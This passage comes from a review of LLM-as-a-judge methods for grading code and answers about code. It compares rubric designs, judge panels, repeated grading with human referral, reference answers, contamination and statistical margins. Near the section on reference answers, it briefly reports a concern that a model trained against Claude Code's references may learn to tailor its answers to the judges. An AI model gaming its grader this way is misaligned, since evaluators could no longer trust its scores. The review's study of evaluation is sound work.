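Judges may not use the extra points on a longer scale. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability that a programming contest had accepted a program. The models could give any number from 0 to 1, but under one set of instructions one of them used only eight different values. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 181 of the 517 programs a probability of exactly 1, although the contest had accepted only 158.

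Repairing first gave higher grades than direct grading in every comparison. A program that does not work at all may need only one small repair, so counting repairs can make a serious fault look minor. The same could happen with explanations. The false answer about the C++ map that differs from a true one only by the word "not" needs just one correction.

### Comparing two programs criterion by criterion

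Evaluators often only need to know which of two answers is better. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tested whether explicit criteria help a judge predict which of two programs people prefer. They used 3,785 pairs covering tasks such as web pages, games and scientific computing. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, could choose either program or call a tie, and often had the programs' output or screenshots.

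Their full method has several steps:

1. A model writes criteria for the task.
2. The judge decides which program is better on each criterion.
3. A model divides tied criteria into finer ones, and the judge compares the programs again.
4. The judge repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order, and the method discards verdicts that change.
5. A final judge weighs the remaining verdicts and chooses a program.

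The judge also received guidance on what people care about. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote this guidance by comparing human choices with the judge's choices on separate pairs.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Always choose the first program | 45.0% |
| Pathak and colleagues' method, as rerun by Li and colleagues | 48.1% |
| Score each program separately by criteria (best result) | 55.0% |
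| One overall verdict | 60.4% |
| Compare the programs on each criterion | 61.8% |
| One overall verdict, with the guidance | 64.4% |
| Full method | 66.3% |

Scoring the programs separately worked less well than asking for one overall verdict. A small difference that is obvious side by side is easy to miss when each program is scored on its own. Comparing the programs on each criterion did 1.4 points better than an overall verdict, but chance could explain a lead that small.

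Most of the full method's gain came from the guidance. Adding it to a single overall verdict raised agreement by 4 points, and using criteria as well added another 1.9. An evaluator who has some human grades might therefore gain more by telling the judge where it tends to differ from people than by building an elaborate set of criteria.

The check for order was also useful. Before it, the first program won 44% of the verdicts on single criteria and the second 32%. Afterwards the shares were 40% and 42%. (The paper's figures for how many verdicts the check removed are inconsistent, implying either 26% or 34%.)

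An example from Li and colleagues shows how a judge can check many criteria and still miss the main point. The task was to draw Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its two neighbours' states, giving eight possible cases. The first program gets three of them wrong and draws a single diagonal line instead of a spreading triangle. The second gets all eight right.

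The judge preferred the first program when it gave one overall verdict, because the code was simpler. The full method correctly chose the second, but without finding the error that should have decided the verdict. None of the criteria listed in the second program's favour covers whether the eight cases are right. They cover matters such as colour, readability and how cells at the edges are treated, though the pattern never reaches the edges in either program's output. On one criterion, the method credited the second program with letting users change the number of rows while it runs, which neither program does.

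### Whether to split a rubric into separate checks

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the close agreement between judges and people in *SWE Atlas*, where kappa reached 0.88, to self-contained yes/no items. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), appears to contradict them. It found that judges were usually more accurate with one whole rubric, and recommends that as the default.

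None of RAND's material was about code. It consisted of:

- 235 essays by school students;
- 48 answers to specialised biology questions;
- 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software;
- 596 replies from language models to harmful requests.

People had already graded all the material, with experts grading the essays, biology answers and logs. Dev and colleagues used five models, all now old, as judges and measured how far the models' scores were from the human scores on average.

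They split the rubrics in two ways. For the essays and the replies to harmful requests, a model divided a general rubric into weighted subcriteria, and an algorithm adjusted the weights using examples that other models had written and graded. For the biology answers and DNA logs, the judge answered yes or no to each item in a separate request, and a program added up the results. Each cell of the table gives the average error with the whole rubric, then with the split one, as a percentage of the scale.

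| Judge | Essays, subcriteria | Harmful requests, subcriteria | Biology, item by item | DNA logs, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 3.8 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 4.1 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 4.5 / 7.6 |
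| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 13.1 |

Subcriteria written by a model increased the error in all ten comparisons. This does not conflict with the results from *SWE Atlas*, because the judges had different tasks. RAND's judges had to reproduce a score that people had given the work as a whole, so the subcriteria and their weights had to match how people form an overall opinion. A judge can be right about every subcriterion and still produce a total that differs from a person's overall impression. In *SWE Atlas*, people and judges answered the same yes/no items, and the researchers compared those answers directly.

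For the replies to harmful requests, for example, three people had each judged whether a reply did what the request asked, and Dev and colleagues added their votes to make a score from 0 to 3. If the three usually agreed, most scores were 0 or 3. A weighted average of nine subcriteria will often fall between 0 and 3, even when the judge interprets the reply correctly.

Checking items one at a time, which is closer to the approach in *SWE Atlas*, gave mixed results. On the biology answers, it helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many items at once, but with only 48 answers, most of these differences could be chance. On the DNA logs, all five judges did worse when they checked items one at a time.

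Pathak and colleagues' exam results are the closest evidence for code, and they favour showing the judge the whole rubric at once. Grading one step at a time gave scores that were on average 11.5 marks out of 35 too low, despite instructions to grade liberally. The judge was also worse at telling which exams were better, because the correlation was lower and deducting the same number of marks from every exam would not have changed it.

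One likely reason is that the steps were not self-contained. In the exam's rubric for reading a file of cricket players, one step is "Create a new player using this information." "This information" refers to the previous step, so a judge that sees only this step has to guess what it means. Raghavendra and colleagues' items avoid this problem because each makes sense alone.

The studies are therefore compatible. Writing separate, self-contained items gives people and judges the same narrow questions, which probably makes agreement easier. Having a model break up a general rubric does not achieve this, and sending items to the judge in separate requests adds its own risks. For answers about code, the safest design on this evidence is a list of self-contained items that the judge sees all at once. A proper test would compare people's verdicts with a judge's verdicts on the same items, checked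 both together and separately.

### Several judges

A panel of judges is safer than a single judge when the evaluator does not know which judge is best. Amin and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judge 517 programs that the contest's own tests had accepted or rejected. They measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen accepted program above a randomly chosen rejected one, where guessing would give 50%. The four judges averaged 80% individually, and a panel that combined their rankings reached 87%, but DeepSeek alone reached 92%.

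An evaluator who can test the candidate judges should therefore consider using only the best one. Pathak and colleagues' exam results also suggest this, since one judge with the whole rubric did at least as well as the panel.

The best judge also depends on the task. Amin and colleagues made harmless edits to accepted programs, such as adding a comment. DeepSeek lowered its score noticeably after 27 of 180 such edits, and Claude after only 1 of 129, although Claude was the worst of the four judges at ranking the contest programs. A panel of judges can reduce the effect of one member's odd reactions, but not of mistakes that its members share.

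### Repeated grading and referral to people

Repeated grading can show where a model's grades are uncertain, even when taking the majority grade does little to correct them. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SURE that uses repetition for this purpose. A model grades each answer 20 times, and a person grades the answer instead if the model's grades vary too much.

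This works only if the judge's repeated verdicts tend to differ when it is wrong. Yang and colleagues' formula for repeated votes shows roughly how much that matters. Suppose a judge gives the wrong yes/no verdict 30% of the time, an evaluator refers every case where the 20 verdicts are not unanimous to people, and those people correct every mistake they see.

| Error correlation between repeated verdicts | Cases sent to people | Errors left after referral | Errors left if people got the same number of random cases |
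|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41% | 12% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 26% | 28% |

Referring cases to a person removes more than half of the errors when the correlation is 0.7. At 0.95, which is typical of the Qwen3 models in Yang and colleagues' study, few cases are referred and most of the errors remain.

An easier way to find doubtful cases is to ask the judge how confident it is, but it may be confident and wrong. In Amin and colleagues' study, DeepSeek made 47 errors. In 27 of them, the contest had accepted the program, but DeepSeek put the chance of acceptance at 20% or less. A rule that flagged only programs with probabilities near 50% would have missed all 27.

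An evaluator should also have people check a random sample of cases where the judge seems certain. Otherwise, nobody can tell how many of the judge's consistent grades are wrong.

### Reference answers and access to the code

Some of a judge's errors come from missing information. Amin and colleagues first gave their judges only a label identifying the contest problem, then repeated the grading with the full problem statement. For the three judges that used the same model both times, the chance of rating an accepted program above a rejected one rose by 13 to 30 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from about 53%, little better than guessing, to 82%. Neither a longer scale nor a panel produced a gain this large in any of these experiments.

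Giving the judges records of how the participants had worked with AI tools improved the rankings produced by Claude and GPT-5.2 by about 7 points each, but made no detectable difference to those of the other two judges.

A reference answer gives the judge facts it lacks, but it also limits what the judge can recognise as correct. For example, the reference from Van Mullem and colleagues did not mention the rounding error. A question-specific rubric can list several acceptable answers, as the anagram rubric does, but only those its writers thought of.

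Letting the judge read and run the code could fix some errors of this kind. For the question about the C++ map, a compiler would show that `[]` does not work in the `const` method, regardless of the reference answer. Pathak and colleagues applied the same principle on a small scale by using a compiler to find syntax errors and an ordinary program to add up the marks, so the model judged only the logic.

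Running the code would not show what a complete answer should include or why someone designed the program that way, although old discussions or design notes might explain the design. A judge also has to recognise what the output means. Li and colleagues' method could use program output where it was available, but the criteria listed for the Rule 30 example omit the fact that one program computes the wrong pattern.

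No judge in these experiments could search a project's files or run its code while grading an explanation, so it is unknown how much that access would help. A useful experiment would have a judge grade the same answers with and without it. Some of the reference answers would contain deliberate errors, to test whether the judge corrects them.

### What the methods cost

Dev and colleagues paid people without specialist training $60 an hour to grade essays. Each took about five hours to grade 47 essays, which works out to $6.38 per essay. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays with the whole rubric in ten seconds for about 19 cents, or 0.4 cents each. The GPT-4.1 figures use API prices from July 2025 and exclude the cost of the expert grades needed to check the model's grades.

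At those rates, grading an essay 20 times would cost 8 cents. If 41% of the essays then went to people, the human grading would add about $2.60 per essay, so the cost of referral depends almost entirely on how many cases people read. Answers about a large project would cost more for both people and models to grade, because people take longer to verify them and a judge that reads the code has much more text to process.

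Grading each criterion separately requires more judgments. Li and colleagues' full method required about 20 verdicts on criteria for each pair of programs, then repeated them with the programs in the opposite order. Handling tied criteria in batches reduced the extra requests needed to refine them from about 26 per pair to 3. The judges in Amin and colleagues' study also differed in speed. GPT-5.2 took less than two seconds per program, while DeepSeek, the most accurate judge, took 78 to 92 seconds.

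Writing a rubric can cost far more than applying it. Mohammad and colleagues spent 12 hours on each question-specific rubric, which would cost $720 at $60 an hour. They graded 60 answers with each rubric, so writing it would cost $12 per answer, nearly twice what RAND paid a person to grade an essay. If evaluators used the same rubric for 1,000 answers, writing it would cost 72 cents per answer, so question-specific rubrics make the most sense for a fixed set of questions that many models will answer.

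## What benchmark records and developers' choices show about the scores

A judge can match human graders closely and still measure the wrong thing, such as how similar an answer is to the reference or whether the model has seen the question before. Evaluators can look for these errors by checking which answers developers choose while they work, the dates of the questions, and how the reference answers were made.

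### Judges and developers' choices

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 model judges with the choices of developers using coding assistants. Its framework, TRACE, covers three settings, with about 500 choices from each. In autocompletion, a code editor offered two continuations of a developer's file and the developer accepted one. In chat, the developer asked for code and chose between two replies. In editing, the developer selected some code, described a change and chose between two results.

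The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order. On the remaining pairs, the best judge agreed with the developer 68% of the time for autocompletion, 67% for chat and 56% for edits, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper's headline figures changed between versions, and these come from the latest.)

Discarding unstable verdicts makes some judges look better than they are. Atla Selene 1, a model trained specially for judging, had the highest accuracy in chat, at 67%, but this falls to 24% when unstable verdicts count as wrong. It must therefore have given stable verdicts on only about 36% of the pairs. GPT-5 mini was nearly as accurate, at 66%, and gave stable verdicts on about 88%, so it would be far more useful in practice.

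No judge could match developers' choices 100% of the time, because developers want different things. On 30 pairs from each setting, the majority view of human annotators matched the developer's choice 83% of the time for autocompletion, 70% for chat and 67% for edits. With only 30 pairs, the true figure for edits could be from about 49% to 81%, so people may be little better than judges at predicting which edit a developer will prefer.

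### How TRACE finds rubric items and weights

TRACE also estimates what the judges and the developers care about. For each setting, it works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists differences between the two responses in 90 pairs, and three engineers explain their own choices on 30 pairs.
2. A language model merges both lists into ten rubric items, such as "code explanation and clarity".
3. GPT-5.1 scores each pair on each item: −1 if the first response is better, 1 if the second is, and 0 if they are equal or its verdict changes with the order.
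4. A logistic regression estimates how strongly each item predicts the developers' choices. Separate regressions do the same for each judge.

In essence, each regression fits the equation

log-odds of choosing the second response = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₀s₁₀

where each s is a pair's score on one item and each b is the item's weight. GPT-5's weight for explanation in chat was 0.355 higher than the developers' weight. If developers gave explanation no weight at all and two replies were otherwise equal, GPT-5 would choose the better-explained one about 59% of the time.

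Across all the judges, the weights differed significantly from the developers' on 8 of the 30 items. In autocompletion, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code's logic fitted the task, and less to whether the code was explicit and clear. In chat, they gave more weight to explanation and less to details specific to the developer's problem.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that judges prefer longer explanations in chat, despite instructions to ignore length, while people prefer shorter ones. Their evidence that the two groups differ on explanation is stronger than their evidence that they differ on length. The explanation item combines clarity with detail, and no judge differed significantly from developers in chat on the separate conciseness item. The published gaps also can't show whether developers prefer shorter explanations or just like detailed ones less than the judges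 do.

The chat sample also leaves out prompts that mainly asked for an explanation, and both replies had to contain code. Three paragraphs of commentary may be tiresome when a user wants a bug fixed, but a user who asks how a function works wants an explanation. Judges may well overvalue length in explanations of code too, but this experiment did not test them.

Some of the 35 differences the researchers list for single judges are probably due to chance. With 13 judges and 30 items there are 390 comparisons, and a 5% threshold would produce about 20 differences even if judges and developers had the same weights. Pooling the judges gives firmer results, but the developers' weights come from only 500 choices per setting, and a chance error in one of those weights would shift every judge's gap in the same direction.

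Developers' choices are also a poor standard for judging whether an answer's claims are true, though a good one for judging how much detail it should have. Like the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' experiment, a developer choosing between two chat replies may miss an error and prefer the false one.

### Answers that the model may remember

A high accuracy score could mean that a model understood the code or that the answer was in its training data. Alebachew and colleagues, whose reference answers are public on Stack Overflow, conclude from three kinds of evidence that high scores often come from reproducing those answers.

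The best evidence on whether the models had seen the answers in training is a comparison by date. Without access to the code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 out of 10 on questions posted before its training data ended and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Both drops are unlikely to be due to chance, but the later questions may also be harder or concern newer versions of the software. Giving Claude access to the code raised its score by 0.41 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. If the newer questions were difficult only because Claude had not seen their answers, we would expect the code to help more with them than with the older ones.

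In a second test, the researchers told Claude to ignore what it already knew and use only material retrieved from the project. It scored 6.11. Its earlier answers from memory had scored 5.88 with Claude as judge and 7.21 with GPT-4o, an average of 6.54. The researchers used only Claude for the second test. If Claude was also the only judge, 6.11 should be compared with 5.88 rather than the average, and the score rose.

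The third kind of evidence is five answers that are near copies of the accepted ones. Some of the resemblance could arise without copying. One answer told the developer to replace `int` with `Integer`, a standard fix in Java, and another used the phrase "Stateful Behaviour", WireMock's own name for a feature. The researchers do not count how many of the high-scoring answers were near copies, so "often" overstates their evidence. They could test the claim by measuring how closely every answer matches its accepted answer, then comparing questions from before and after the training cutoff.

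Any such test also expires. Models released since have probably trained on the questions that were new to GPT-4o.

Lyu and colleagues tried to remove questions that models could answer from memory, whatever their date. Three models answered each candidate question without the code, and a judge scored the answers. The researchers then calculated

difficulty = −average of (model's score on the question − model's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the model's scores

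over the three models, and discarded the easiest questions. This also removes questions that a good programmer could answer by general reasoning, but it leaves a set on which reading the code matters more.

The researchers filtered the questions using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also appear in the benchmark's results. The filtering therefore partly explains these models' low scores without the code. It does not fully explain why models score lower without the code, because GPT-4.1 was not used in the filtering and still gained 9.7 points out of 50 from exploring the code.

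### How evaluators make reference answers

| Benchmark | Who wrote the first version | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A language model with retrieved code, helped by four developers | Two experts, and a third if they seriously disagreed |
| Lyu and colleagues | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Annotators who explored the code and wrote their own answers, then an expert |
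| Alebachew and colleagues | A Stack Overflow user | The person who asked the question, by accepting the answer |

Peng and colleagues' reviewers changed an average of about 42 words per answer. The finished answers average 267 words, so at least 84% of the wording came from the first drafts. That may mean the drafts were good, or that reviewers accepted plausible statements they would not have written themselves. The number of words changed doesn't show which, because adding a single "not" can reverse an answer. Omissions are probably the errors reviewers were most likely to miss, since it is easier to check a sentence than to notice that one is missing.

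A better answer can lose points for including something the reference omits. Suppose the reference for the C++ map question is the fully correct answer in the earlier table of invented replies, and a candidate correctly adds that `at` works even when the stored type has no default value. Peng and colleagues instruct their judge to consider lowering the relevance score for information that is not in the reference, unless it is clearly relevant and accurate. But the judge receives only the question and the two answers, not the code or the C++ standard, so it has to rely on its training to assess whether the addition meets that condition. It might also lower the accuracy score because the answer differs from the reference.

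The length of the reference matters too. References average 76 words for the Reflex project and 86 for Streamlink, but 508 for Conan. A typical 250-word answer would contain a lot of material missing from a Reflex reference and be half as long as a Conan one, so a strict judge could mark it down in both cases. Models scored 3.6 points lower on these three projects than on the other twelve. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training data contained less about the three projects, but the unusual length of the references could also explain it.

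References can also favour a family of models. Claude Code wrote the first version of Lyu and colleagues' references, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on their benchmark, with 40.67 out of 50 against 39.46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have given better answers, but models from the same company might also choose similar details to mention, and a judge that compares answers with the reference would reward the overlap.

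Lyu and colleagues trained their own small model on examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rewarded it for answers that scored well against Claude Code's references. It beat GPT-4o by 2.31 points, but some of that lead could come from learning what this kind of reference contains. They acknowledge that a model trained this way may learn to tailor its answers to the judges, although they saw no sign of this in a few case studies.

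Despite these problems, a judge that cannot read the code is usually better off with a reference, because otherwise each verdict depends on what the judge happens to recall about the project. In the Sphinx example, GPT-5.1 credited the work to the wrong component. A judge could not detect that error from the answer's prose alone, but the reference names the right class and methods. Using a reference also means that every system is graded against the same facts, and anyone who finds an error in the reference can correct it once and regrade all the answers.

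### Different judges in different papers

Three papers report scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same five criteria. The table converts them all to a scale out of 100.

| Study | Judge | Questions | Without the code | With access to the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 720 | 54.7 | 60.0 to 65.7, in four set-ups |
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same 720 | Not tested | 57.2 and 63.9, in two set-ups |
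| Lyu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 260 others | 51.0 | 78.9 |

Gemini seems to do best on the questions that Lyu and colleagues selected for being hard, probably because the studies differ in too many ways for their scores to be compared. They used different judges, scales, judge instructions and agents. Peng and colleagues let their agents take 10 steps per question, while Lyu and colleagues allowed 25 turns. The change of judge alone could account for a difference this large, since Alebachew and colleagues' two judges gave the same answers by Claude scores that differed by the equivalent of 13 points out of 100.

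Even two studies with the same questions may use different rubrics. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues write that they left the benchmark's rubric unmodified, but the instructions they print for their judge are much shorter. Those instructions give one question per criterion and a scale from 0 to 10, without describing the scale or warning the judge to keep high scores rare. Under these instructions, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 89.2 with semantic search. The best of the 32 systems in Peng and colleagues' paper averaged 70.8. These figures alone don't show that Gemini 3 Flash is better than that system, let alone 18 points better.

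The difference also affects the pass rates. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues describe 70 points as the benchmark's pass mark, but Peng and colleagues didn't set one. Only three of the 32 systems Peng and colleagues evaluated averaged 70 or more.

Comparisons within one study are safer, because the same judge grades both sides under the same instructions. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues varied the pass mark from 50 to 90 and found that semantic search beat deep agentic search at every pass mark for all four models. The size of its lead depended on the pass mark, ranging from 28 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash.

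To compare systems from different papers, an evaluator would need to collect the saved answers and have one judge grade them all. The evaluator would also have to check that the questions match, since a benchmark can change while keeping its name. Lyu and colleagues list *SWE-QA* with 576 questions, 48 from each of 12 projects, but it now has 720 questions from 15 projects.

### How large a gap has to be

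Small differences between systems may be luck even when the same judge graded them. Some questions suit one system and some suit another, so a different set of questions could reverse the order. The 95% margin of error for the gap between two systems is roughly

margin = 1.96 × standard deviation of the gaps on single questions ÷ √number of questions

The results of Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues imply standard deviations of 26 to 36 points out of 100 between the two kinds of search. The table applies those values to the sizes of three benchmarks. Other systems and judges would give somewhat different margins.

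| Benchmark size | Standard deviation of 26 | Standard deviation of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 questions (*RubberDuckBench*) | ±13.2 | ±18.2 |
| 260 questions (*SWE-QA-Pro*) | ±3.2 | ±4.4 |
| 720 questions (*SWE-QA*) | ±1.9 | ±2.6 |

The top three systems in Peng and colleagues' results scored 70.79, 70.66 and 70.15, and by this estimate their order could be due to chance. In Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.4 points when the scores are converted to a scale of 100, which could also be chance. Their small model leads GPT-4o by 4.6 points on that scale, only just outside the wider margin.

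Mohammad and colleagues tested the differences between models' scores on *RubberDuckBench*. Grok 4 came first, but it was not significantly better than 9 of the 19 other models according to the paper's abstract, or 12 according to its body. The benchmark's 15 questions are too few to detect a real difference of several points, so these models may still differ in quality.

More questions would shrink these margins, but not a judge's bias towards one system. With few questions, even one disputed rule can noticeably change the overall score. If all 15 questions in *RubberDuckBench* count equally and a rater takes two of the seven points off a defensible "no" to the C++ map question in every attempt, the model's overall score falls by 1.9 percentage points.
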